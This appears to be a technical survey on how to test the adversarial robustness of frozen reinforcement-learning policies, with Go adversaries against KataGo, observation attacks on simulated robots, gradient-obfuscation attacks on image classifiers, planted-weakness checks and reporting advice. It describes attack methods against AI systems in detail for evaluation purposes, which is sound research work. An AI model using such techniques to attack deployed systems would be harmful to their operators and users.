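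A tester with a fixed amount of compute therefore has reason to split some of it among runs from different starting points, but each run must last long enough to get past its slow early stage. These studies don't give a rule for how to split it. Tseng and colleagues could not predict how much more training the "atari" adversary would need to win even 10% of games at 65,536 visits, or whether it ever would.

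### KataGo since 2024

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the "gift" and "continuous" attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 program, "continuous" won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and "gift" won 0% at 512 visits, down from 91%. The "big" adversary later succeeded, which showed that the program had learned to resist these two attacks but was still vulnerable to others that use rings.

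KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a similar assessment in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Ring fights can differ in size, in the number of free points around each group and in many other details, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

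In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo, started new games from positions where a ring was already present, and played each position 30 times. A purely convolutional network lost to the attack 70.44% of the time, and the mixed network lost 23.91% of the time. The mixed network seems to handle rings better. But this adversary, too, was trained against a different network, so the figures don't show how often a new adversary trained against the mixed network would win. In the earlier transformer experiment, retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 2.5% at 512 visits to 78% at 65,536 visits.

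KataGo has changed a good deal since those tests. It gained strong new networks in March and April 2026, according to its training log, including one with 40 blocks of layers, compared with 18 in the May 2024 program. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer networks. No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against any of these networks, so how much training an adversary would need to beat them is unknown.

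## How much does the result depend on the adversary's algorithm and settings?

In tests on simulated robots, the return a frozen policy earns under attack varies so much with the adversary's learning algorithm and settings that these choices can reverse the ranking of the policies being tested. Researchers can measure this variation because an adversary that alters a robot's sensor readings can train in under an hour of processor time. They can train hundreds or thousands of adversaries against one frozen policy, give them all the same powers and compare the damage. Attacking a Go program takes so much more compute that researchers train only a few adversaries per program.

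### Six attacks on one policy

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that earns most of its reward by moving forward. They attacked the policy in six ways, each of which could shift every reading by up to 0.15 on a common scale. They averaged the returns over 50 episodes.

| Attack | How it picks the false observation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,117 |
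| Critic attack | Lowers the return that a value network predicts | 5,761 |
| Random noise | At random | 5,486 |
| Maximal action difference | Changes the robot's action as much as possible | 1,836 |
| Snooping | Does the same to an imitation of the policy | 1,637 |
| Robust SARSA | Makes the robot choose the action with the lowest predicted return | 489 |
| Learned adversary (SA-RL) | Learns by trial and error which reports do the most harm | −660 |

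A tester who tried only random noise would have reported that the policy keeps 77% of its return. Robust SARSA, the strongest earlier attack, nearly stopped the robot. The learned adversary made it run backward, so the return was negative.

Robust SARSA first runs the frozen policy undisturbed and trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The training penalizes Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because the network has seen only the policy's own actions and its slopes could otherwise be misleading. During an episode, the attack uses gradients to find the permitted observation that leads to the worst action:

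ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of Q(s, π(ŝ))

Q is learned from undisturbed episodes, so it estimates the return of each action as if the attack were about to stop. An SA-RL adversary can learn a series of false observations that do harm only in combination. In theory, a perfectly trained SA-RL adversary is at least as strong as any other attack in the class.

Zhang and colleagues also used such adversaries in training. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the agent on one batch of experience with the adversary fixed, then updates the adversary with the agent fixed, and repeats. They then test the finished policy against new adversaries. On HalfCheetah, the lowest reward under attack was 2,170 for an ATLA policy without memory and 4,806 for one with an LSTM and SA-Reg. SA-Reg penalizes the policy for changing its action when an observation shifts within the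 permitted range.

Zhang and colleagues trained Robust SARSA with 30 settings and SA-RL with 100 to 200 per policy, and kept the strongest adversary of each kind. Across seven training methods and four robots, SA-RL did more damage than Robust SARSA in 23 of 28 cases. Four of the five exceptions were policies trained with ATLA. These policies had already been trained against an SA-RL-type adversary, which may have made them harder for a new one to attack, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

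### Do the same settings work against every policy?

In their 2026 paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained policies with six methods:

- SA-Reg, the penalty described above, used alone.
- Radial, which trains on the worst action probabilities that a permitted observation could cause.
- SA-ATLA, which is ATLA with an SA-RL adversary.
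- PA-ATLA, which is ATLA with a PA-AD adversary, the kind with a director and an actor.
- WocaR-RL, which trains an extra network to estimate how each action would turn out under attack and favors actions that hold up.
- Advis, their own method, which estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes, so it needs neither an extra network nor extra practice.

They first attacked one policy from each method with PA-AD at 432 different settings. The grid combined six learning rates for each of the adversary's two networks, two activation functions, three strengths of a bonus for random behavior and two limits on the size of each PPO update. For each policy, they listed the 5% of settings that gave the strongest attacks, about 22, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of settings that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either.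 For example, two lists of 22 with four settings in common would score 4/40, or 0.1.

The lists overlapped little. Settings that produced a strong adversary against one policy often produced a weak one against another, so a tester who tunes the attack on one policy and reuses the settings on others will tend to overestimate the others' robustness. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed. Running the same grid twice against the same policy would show how much, but Andam and colleagues do not report doing this. The low overlap also does not show how much weaker the attack would be with reused settings, since the 30th-best setting might be nearly as strong as the best.

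The main results come from training 2,328 adversaries for each combination of method and robot: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. The three grids contain 776 settings in total, each run with three random seeds. By the study's count, earlier papers used between 30 and 216 adversaries. A small search can easily miss rare but damaging settings. If 2% of settings produce a damaging adversary, a random draw of 30 settings will miss all of them about 55% of the time, and a draw of 200 will miss them about 2% of the time.

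### The best attack in theory and in practice

Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot. The table gives its lowest return under each kind of attack at a perturbation size of 0.05.

| Training method | Unattacked | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
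| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Robust SARSA cut the PA-ATLA policy's return to 1,624, below Advis's lowest result, but a tester who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA was by far the most robust method. Both attacks are allowed to report the same false observations, so a good enough SA-RL adversary could have matched Robust SARSA. All 600 SA-RL adversaries therefore had an optimisation gap of at least about 3,100 points.

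Across six training methods and three robots, Robust SARSA was the strongest attack in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SA-RL had usually been the strongest. Robust SARSA may have done better this time because Andam and colleagues tried 144 settings for it instead of 30. Its learning problem is also easier, because it only has to predict the returns of a policy that is running normally, whereas SA-RL has to discover a harmful strategy by trial and error. Robust SARSA is not always the stronger attack on a policy trained against a learned adversary. The SA-ATLA policy for HalfCheetah was trained against an SA-RL adversary, yet its return was 974 under Robust SARSA and only 343 under SA-RL.

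These returns are interquartile means over 1,000 episodes, so they leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes and are not quite expected returns. A robot that fell early in a fifth of its episodes could score as well as one that never fell, so an attack that succeeds only occasionally looks weaker than it is.

Errors in the code can also weaken an attack. SA-Reg searches for the permitted observation that changes the robot's action most. Its original code starts at the true observation, where both the change and its gradient are zero, so the search needs random noise to start. Andam and colleagues found that the code made this noise far too small early in training, and that later projects had copied the error. The error affected the training of policies, but in a test it would make a policy look robust.

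### What happened to WocaR-RL?

WocaR-RL, which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a reputation as one of the strongest defenses. In Andam and colleagues' test, its HalfCheetah policy had the highest score of the six policies without an attack (5,666) and the lowest under the strongest attack (−89). One possible explanation is that earlier tests were too weak to expose its vulnerability.

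The main reason seems to be that WocaR-RL was trained without SA-Reg, although the original method includes a weighted version of it. Andam and colleagues left SA-Reg out of every other method to measure each idea separately. They restored it in a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), where WocaR-RL earned 4,786 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 4,397 under the same kinds of attack. The −89 is therefore weak evidence about the full method.

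The original code also estimates the harm from perturbations of a fixed size, 0.01, on every robot, while the new version raises the size during training to the full test value. The new experiments use a newer version of the simulator. Andam and colleagues add that the original code omits the state weights described in the 2022 paper, so the published results may not come from the method as written.

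*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in between, for WocaR-RL trained with WocaR-RL's own regularizer. The HalfCheetah policy scored 4,388 unattacked and 1,566 under the strongest attack. Nakanishi's group used far fewer adversaries than Andam and colleagues, yet did more damage than the larger search did to WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. The two groups attacked different policies trained with different code, so we can't separate the strength of the attack from the quality of the training. A robustness figure applies only to the frozen policy that was tested, and even two policies trained by the same named method can differ by thousands of points.

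### Why the mean, the minimum and CVaR disagree

A tester who trains hundreds of adversaries per policy has to decide how to summarize the results. Suppose 100 adversaries attack each of two policies. Policy A earns a return of 5,000 against 90 of them and 0 against the other ten. Policy B earns 3,000 against all 100. Policy A has the higher mean (4,500) and median (5,000) but the lower minimum (0).

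Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the mean and the minimum. It is the average return over the most damaging fraction α of the adversaries. With N adversaries sorted from the lowest attacked return J₁ upward, and k = αN,

CVaR_α = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_k) / k

In the example, policy A has a CVaR of 0 at α = 10%, 3,000 at 25% and 4,000 at 50%, while policy B has a CVaR of 3,000 at every α. So policy B ranks higher when α is below 25%, and policy A ranks higher when α is above 25%.

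The same thing happened with real policies. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD settings and found that the mean and the median both favored an agent whose reward some adversaries had reduced to almost nothing. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg for α up to about 2%, or about 47 of the 2,328 adversaries, and a lower one above that. Most adversaries did less harm to SA-Reg than to Advis, but a few found a serious weakness in SA-Reg.

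The mean also depends on how many weak settings the tester includes. Adding a thousand adversaries with a useless learning rate would raise the mean but not the minimum. It would also raise CVaR, because the worst 1% of a longer list includes weaker adversaries. An α of 1% is a share of the tester's own grid, not the probability that a deployed robot will meet such an attacker.

CVaR is still useful as a check on the minimum, because a single lucky measurement can make the minimum too low. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where typical attacks matter more. A larger α makes sense if attackers choose their settings carelessly, but an attacker who searches as thoroughly as the tester will use the strongest adversary found.

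### Is Advis really the most robust?

Andam and colleagues' own method had the highest worst result on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, its worst result was 4,111, ahead of Radial at 4,028. On the one-legged Hopper it was 1,569, with SA-Reg second at 1,129, and on Walker2d it was 2,155.

The way they chose the policies weakens this result. They tuned each training method over many settings, attacked the most promising policies with the full set of adversaries, and reported the policy that did best, with its scores from those same attacks. A method with more candidates has more chances to produce a policy that holds up by luck, and Advis had at least 90 combinations of settings while SA-Reg had at most 72. Zhang and colleagues reduced the role of luck by training 21 policies per method with the same settings and reporting the one with median robustness.

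The comparison also left out the strongest existing combinations. In the companion paper, WocaR-RL with SA-Reg kept 4,397 on HalfCheetah and 4,444 on Walker2d, and Radial with SA-Reg kept 4,614 and 3,977. All four figures are higher than those for Advis, which led only on Hopper.

### PPO or SAC as the attacker's learning algorithm

SA-RL and PA-AD specify what an adversary sees and does, but not which algorithm trains it. Most tests use PPO, which learns from each new batch of experience and then discards it, whereas soft actor-critic (SAC) stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries with both algorithms, and in some cases the choice of algorithm determined the outcome.

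| Frozen policy | Unattacked | SA-RL trained with PPO | SA-RL trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO with SA-Reg | 4,323 | 4,101 | 293 |
| Hopper, plain PPO | 3,018 | 871 | 2,828 |

A tester who used only PPO would have judged the first policy almost immune. The SAC-trained adversary's result has a standard deviation of 900 over 20 episodes, which would be consistent with the robot falling almost immediately in 19 episodes and walking normally in one.

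Whether SAC or PPO produced the more damaging adversary depended largely on the robot. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked ten policies per robot. On Walker2d, the strongest SAC-trained adversary did more damage than the strongest PPO-trained one against all ten policies. On Hopper, the PPO-trained adversaries did more damage against nine of the ten, though the margins were small against policies trained with SAC. Settings tuned on one robot may therefore transfer poorly to another, as settings tuned on one policy do.

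The strongest attack sometimes required no adversary training. A policy trained with SAC comes with a network that predicts the return of each action, much like the one that Robust SARSA has to train. Nakanishi and colleagues used gradients to find observations that lowered the predicted return. This was the most damaging attack on seven of their 20 SAC-trained policies. Only someone with access to that network, such as the developer, can run this attack.

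### The cost of a thorough search

In the companion paper, the full set of attacks took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each method on each robot: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust SARSA. Training a HalfCheetah policy took between one and five hours of wall-clock time. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the attacks used to choose which policies to report.

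Two-thirds of the compute went to PA-AD, which was the strongest attack in only one of the 18 cases in the first paper. Its advantage is greatest with large observations such as images, and these three robots have only 11 or 17 readings. Splitting the compute more evenly among the three attacks might have found stronger adversaries without using more compute, and replacing some PPO runs with SAC runs might have helped more.

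To save compute, testers often use random search, which draws settings at random from the same ranges as a grid instead of trying every combination. Andam and colleagues tried this with Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA policies, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. None of these searches beat the strongest attack from the grid, though they came closer as the number of settings grew. The grid had 144 settings, more than twice as many as the largest random search, so the experiment doesn't show that a grid is better for the same compute. One advantage of a grid is that another researcher can repeat exactly the same settings.

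### Adversaries that explore

An adversary can also get stuck because it stops trying new things too soon. PPO explores by adding random noise to the adversary's output, which mostly produces small variations on what it already does. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, added a bonus to the adversary's reward for exploring more widely. They tested four kinds:

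- State coverage rewards the adversary for spreading its visits evenly over many different situations.
- Policy coverage rewards it for reaching situations that were rare in all its training so far.
- Risk rewards it for drawing the robot toward a chosen bad state, by default the starting position.
- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its own earlier versions.

The coverage bonuses depend on how unusual a situation is, which Zheng and colleagues estimate by measuring its distance to its nearest neighbors among the situations already recorded. A larger distance gives a larger bonus. Exploration can distract the adversary from doing harm, so they start the bonus's weight at 1 and lower it automatically whenever an update makes the attack weaker.

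These adversaries cut the performance of WocaR-RL policies by 34% to 54% on four robots. One of those policies had learned to walk with its body low, and an adversary trained with SA-RL could not topple it or slow it down. An exploring adversary made it lean too far forward and fall. Zheng and colleagues also found that a defense could withstand an adversary trained with one of the four bonuses and fail against an adversary trained with another, so a tester cannot safely pick one bonus in advance.

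The comparison with SA-RL is less favorable to exploration than it looks, because SA-RL was designed to use the policy's full reward and didn't receive it. Zheng and colleagues assume an outside attacker who doesn't know that reward, so they gave both methods a simple signal of whether the robot had completed its task. A developer testing its own policy would have the full reward. Exploration probably helps most when feedback is scarce, as it was for the chess adversary that never won a game.

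They also tested their method in You Shall Not Pass, the game between a runner and a blocker, where the adversary won 83.91% of games with the policy-coverage bonus. Their rerun of Gleave and colleagues' method won 59%, but Gleave and colleagues reported 86% in 2019. Different set-ups may explain this 27-point gap between two runs of the same method, but the gap is larger than the improvement they claim for the new method.

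### Automating the search

Several groups have begun to automate the choice of settings. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks on agents with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond so that the agent can practice on those predictions. The attacks use gradients or trial and error to alter each image before the agent sees it, rather than learning a strategy. The search chooses the type of attack, the number of optimization steps, the perturbation size and a few other settings.

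The search starts from settings that worked against agents with similar internal behavior. A small language model then proposes new settings based on how much each attack lowered the return, how often it changed the agent's action and how long it took. The search eliminates most candidates after brief trials and confirms the best with longer ones.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on the frozen agent DreamerV3 in 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. They measured the drop in return as a share of the unattacked return, which can exceed 1 when the attacked return is negative. On Atari, their method caused an average drop of 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for a language model that used feedback but not the earlier results. On the control tasks, the drops were 0.682, 0.352 and 0.319, respectively. The Atari average is inflated by one game, PrivateEye, which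 had a drop of 7.146. Without that game, the three Atari averages are about 0.79, 0.41 and 0.42, so their method still has a clear lead. However, it also ran about 40% longer on Atari and twice as long on the control tasks.

The best type of attack again differed between tasks. The APGD-CE attack, which raises the network's error step by step, worked best in 17 of the 26 Atari games. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's decision, worked best in 14 of the 20 control tasks. A test using only one of them would have missed much of the damage on the other set of tasks.

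The search's results are hard to use as robustness scores, partly because it selects the perturbation size, so the adversary class is not fixed. In 14 of the 26 Atari games, the selected attack could shift each pixel by 20 or more brightness levels out of 255. In six of those, the allowed shift exceeded 20, the maximum that Guo and colleagues list for the search. Perturbation size can greatly affect the result. When Andam and colleagues doubled it from 0.05 to 0.1 on Walker2d, Advis's return against Robust SARSA fell from 3,190 to 910.

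The search also ranks attacks by a combined score that penalizes slow ones, so it can reject the most damaging attack it finds. In the game Amidar, it selected an attack that removed 90% of the return instead of one that removed 96%.

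## How can a robust policy be told from an adversary that failed to learn?

A high return under attack can mean that the policy is hard to beat or that the adversary learned badly. The win rates of the chess adversaries that never beat the longer-trained agents could not settle which. To separate the two explanations, it helps to split the reported score into parts. Write Ĵ for the average return that a tester measures over a finite number of episodes against the chosen adversary ν. Then

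Ĵ = J*(π) + [J(π, ν) − J*(π)] + [Ĵ − J(π, ν)]

The first term is the worst-case return. The first bracket is the optimisation gap, which is never negative, and the second is the sampling error, which can be positive or negative. The tester can observe only the sum of these three terms.

| Part of the score | More evaluation episodes | Longer adversary training | More adversaries (seeds, settings, algorithms) |
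|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | No change | No change | No change |
| Optimisation gap | No change | Usually smaller | Usually smaller |
| Sampling error | Smaller | No change | Larger, if the tester reports the lowest score as first measured |

The error bars in Holeček and Lisý show variation across ten training runs of the policy, not across the ten adversaries trained for each seat. A narrow error bar therefore means that the ten policies scored alike, but all ten scores could still include a large optimisation gap.

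### A weakness that random exploration almost never finds

Suppose a policy returns 100 in every episode unless the adversary plays one exact sequence of six moves, with ten options for each move, in which case it returns 0. The worst-case return is 0. An untrained adversary picks its moves at random and finds the sequence with probability 10⁻⁶ per episode. Every other sequence leaves the return at 100, so nothing in the rewards favors one move over another, and the adversary keeps guessing. Its chance of finding the weakness at least once in 100,000 training episodes is

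1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

About nine in ten such tests would therefore give a result of 100, the same as for a policy with no weakness. The optimisation gap is 100 points, but the sampling error is zero because every evaluation episode returns the same number. Training ten adversaries with different seeds would raise the chance of a discovery to 63%, and reaching 95% would take about 3 million episodes. Even one discovery may not be enough, because the learning algorithm may adjust the adversary only slightly after one success. It is worth recording the lowest return of any training episode and replaying the moves that caused it.

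The same weakness is easy to find if the adversary gets a signal for partial progress. If the return fell by one point for each correct move from the start of the sequence, an adversary that kept every improvement would find the whole sequence in fewer than 60 episodes on average, though the worst-case return would still be 0.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

Trained agents do have failures nearly this rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell once every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

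Uesato and colleagues' adversary chooses only how an episode starts: the humanoid's pose, or the shape of the track for a simulated car. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails from start x. If f were known, the strongest adversary would repeat the start with the highest f. Estimating f from the finished agent's own failures would take far too many episodes, so they trained a network to predict it from the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which were more frequent and already recorded during training. The search then draws many starts at random, runs the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted f, and repeats until the agent fails.

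For the median car, this search found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid, it needed 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The humanoid search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

A simpler method reran the starts that had caused failures during training. It never found a fall for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others. Random testing was also poor at comparing agents. When Uesato and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen using an estimate guided by the network was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

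The method works only if the finished agent's failures resemble its earlier ones, so it could miss a weakness that first appears late in training. It also applies only to a narrow class of adversaries, those with no influence after the start. The underlying idea applies more widely, though. The Go adversaries, for example, trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents.

### When the lowest score is too low

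Sampling error can make a policy look worse than its true worst case. Suppose 432 adversaries are equally strong, the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, and the tester runs 50 episodes against each. Each average then has a standard error of 500/√50, or about 71. If the tester reports the lowest of the 432 averages, that score will be too low by about three standard errors, or 210 points, on average. With ten adversaries, the error would be about 109 points. Testing more adversaries therefore increases this error, and the reported score may no longer be an upper bound on the worst-case return.

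Scoring the chosen adversary on new episodes, the last step of the basic procedure, removes this bias. Larger first samples only reduce it. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack, which would cut the error in this example to about 47. However, some of their attacks on the walking robot had standard deviations of around 2,000, which would raise the error to about 190. Real adversaries differ in strength, which usually makes the error smaller because chance affects the choice only among adversaries with similar strength. Re-measuring also takes fewer episodes than enlarging the first sample. Running 50 episodes for each of 432 adversaries and 1,000 new ones for the winner takes 22,600 episodes, compared with 432,000 for running 1,000 against each.

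A tester can sometimes get a tighter bound by combining adversaries that are already trained. Suppose the policy's return against adversary A is 0 from one starting position and 100 from another, and adversary B does the reverse. The policy averages 50 against each, but it gets 0 against an adversary that sees the starting position and uses A or B accordingly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the equivalent for image classifiers, counting the best attack on each image instead of the best attack on average. The tester should again use one set of episodes to choose the adversary for each starting position and another to compute the score.

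### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers had already mistaken failed attacks for robustness many times. An attacker changes a picture slightly so that the network misidentifies it, usually by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses presented at a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of these defenses claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, so the standard attacks could no longer find the pictures that would fool the network, even though such pictures still existed.

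Some of these defenses used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. One kind of defense first cleans the picture x with a step g that has no derivative but changes the picture very little, so g(x) ≈ x. The attack runs g as usual to get the classifier's output f(g(x)), but computes the gradient as if g had done nothing:

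∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Against randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Under the original papers' limits on the attacker, six of the seven defenses failed completely and one failed partly. Without any extra adversarial training, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Two other defenses did not hide gradients. One of these, which trained the classifier on attacked pictures, kept 47% accuracy, so some of the claimed robustness was real.

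An adaptive attack is designed around the details of a particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the researchers searched each defense's paper and source code for reasons it might still fail, wrote a new objective for the attack to optimize, and revised that objective after each attempt.

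Hidden gradients could make Robust SARSA and PA-AD fail, but not SA-RL, which learns from rewards alone. SA-RL has trouble learning when the reward signal is flat, as in the six-move example.

### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to test the attack itself. They give it a classifier that certainly has a weakness and see whether the attack finds it:

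1. Take a picture and make two sets of altered copies. One set stays well inside the permitted perturbation size and the other lies exactly at the limit.
2. Keep all the classifier's layers except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the two sets perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Every copy at the limit is now a successful attack within the rules, so a competent attack should find one.

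Zimmermann and colleagues pass an attack if it finds the planted weakness at least 95% of the time. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. One of these attacks found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, and its code had allowed part of the network to change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted weakness and cut the real defense's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

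A planted weakness has to be hard enough to find, or any attack will pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing that gets about as many tries. Two faulty evaluations still passed. In one, Zimmermann's team could not make the test hard enough, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the original researchers had aimed it at the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The classifier with the planted weakness makes no mistakes on the original pictures, so the test could not reveal this error.

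The same idea applies to policies. A tester can wrap the frozen policy in a few lines of code that make it give up when the adversary plays a chosen sequence of moves, and otherwise let it play normally. With ten options per move and 100,000 episodes of random exploration, an adversary would find a planted sequence of four moves almost every time, one of five moves 63% of the time and one of six moves 9.5% of the time. Planting sequences of several lengths shows roughly how rare a weakness the adversary can find within the training budget. If it misses a sequence of two or three moves, the most likely explanation is a bug.

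Simple poker players with known best-response values can serve the same purpose if they are clearly beatable. *AlphaExploitem* leaves out one near-perfect player because a best response wins only about 0.001 big blinds per hand against it, too little to distinguish from random variation.

An adversary's failure to beat a policy is evidence of robustness only if the adversary can find a planted weakness. Even then, the policy may not be robust, because an adversary that can find a short sequence of moves might never learn a long, coordinated plan such as the ring attack in Go.

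### Checks on the real policy

Other checks compare the adversary with alternatives that the rules also allow. If any alternative does more damage, the adversary was not the strongest.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the perturbation size | The return stays level or rises | Training failed at the larger size |
| Substitute random noise | Noise does as much damage as the adversary | The adversary learned nothing useful |
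| Add seeds and algorithms | The results differ widely | Some runs got stuck |
| Double the training | The return is still falling | The budget was too small |
| Reward partial progress | The return drops sharply | The adversary was not exploring enough |
| Give more access to the policy | The return drops sharply | The adversary could not work out the policy's behavior from play |
| Substitute a copy of the policy | The copy does better than the adversary | The search fell short |

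The first check works because an adversary that may shift readings by up to 0.2 may also shift them by only 0.1. If a policy's return is 3,000 with a limit of 0.1 and 3,400 with a limit of 0.2, the adversary trained at 0.2 has an optimisation gap of at least 400. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until every attack succeeds. A robot may have no obvious point of total failure, but a tester can run it blind by feeding it the same reading at every step. Once the limit is large enough for an adversary to do this, the attacked return should be no higher than the blind return.

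Testers who reward an adversary for partial progress should still measure the final result by the policy's real return, because the adversary could collect the partial rewards without lowering that return.

Giving the adversary more access to the policy is a fair check only if the adversary class stays the same. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which trains agents for competitive Pokémon battles, an opponent receives the agent's strategy at every decision and picks the best reply under a fixed estimate of how the battle will go. An agent that relied on tree search had been competitive against a set of fixed opponents, but this informed opponent exploited it in every mode of play. Each result comes from 256 games, so the win rates are uncertain by about plus or minus six percentage points, and a 54% win rate for the opponent would not be clear evidence of a weakness.

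Holeček and Lisý use the last check in the table. If an adversary does worse against the policy than the policy does against itself, it could have done better by simply copying the policy, without any training. Their strongest adversaries all passed. When they instead averaged over the ten adversaries for each seat, the check flagged one result, for two of ten policies trained with their own method on 13-card Goofspiel. By their estimate, that method had also produced the least exploitable policies in the game. Low exploitability scores deserve the closest checking because a strong policy and a failed search both produce them.

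These checks can be misused. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every item on their own, longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not pass them all.

### What does a weaker adversary show?

If adversaries trained with different algorithms perform about equally well, that is some evidence that the search for a strong adversary worked. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trains one adversary with PPO, one with REINFORCE (an older, simpler algorithm), and one to pick the action that a value network rates highest. In two of the three games, the PPO and value-network adversaries reached at least 97% of the REINFORCE adversary's value, and in the third at least 94%. Further training changed the results by less than 1%.

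These percentages may be less reassuring than they look. In these many-agent games, exploitability is the difference between what the adversary earns and what the policy would earn in its place. Suppose the policy earns 98 and the best adversary earns 100, so exploitability is 2. An adversary that earns 97 gets 97% of the best return without finding any weakness. If the paper's percentages refer to returns, as the word "value" suggests, the exploitability estimates could still be far off. Agreement between adversaries can also mislead, as it did when the two Go adversaries leveled off at nearly the same low win rate while a third did far better.

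Dewey and colleagues froze their Liar's Poker agent, Solly, at different stages of training and trained new adversaries against each version in the three-player game. An adversary that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. The adversaries earned about 1.0 per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly became harder to exploit.

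That is plausible, but both figures are lower bounds. The early version loses at least 1.0 per round to its best response and the late one at least 0.25, so the two could in principle be equally exploitable. Every adversary trained for a million steps with the same algorithm, a deep Q-network. As Solly improved, its remaining weaknesses may have become smaller, or only harder to find in a million steps. Dewey and colleagues tried a network with hidden layers four times as large and it did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. They don't report trying longer training or a different algorithm.

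The late result shows a real weakness. Three copies of Solly would break even on average across the seats, so an opponent that earns 0.25 is exploiting it.

Three further experiments would help explain the fall:

- Train adversaries for two and four million steps against both an early and a late version. If only the late result keeps rising, the short training explains part of the fall.
- Play the early adversaries against late Solly. If one earns more than 0.25, the search against the late version clearly fell short.
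- Plant the same weakness in both versions. If the adversaries find it only in the early one, the search has become harder.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge the optimisation gap as well as the sampling error. A report should state:

- **The frozen policy.** Which saved version the tester attacked, its return without an attack, and any search it uses when choosing actions. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code and the exact trained model, because even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors.
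- **The adversary class.** What the adversary may observe and alter, the perturbation size, and its access to the policy.
- **The search.** The algorithms, ranges of settings, seeds, starting points and training budget, including runs that failed, with a curve of the return against the budget.
- **The selection.** How many adversaries competed, how the tester chose the winner, and how many new episodes produced the final score, with its standard error.
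- **The checks.** Which planted weaknesses the adversaries found and which they missed, and whether noise, a copy of the policy or a larger perturbation size gave a surprising result.

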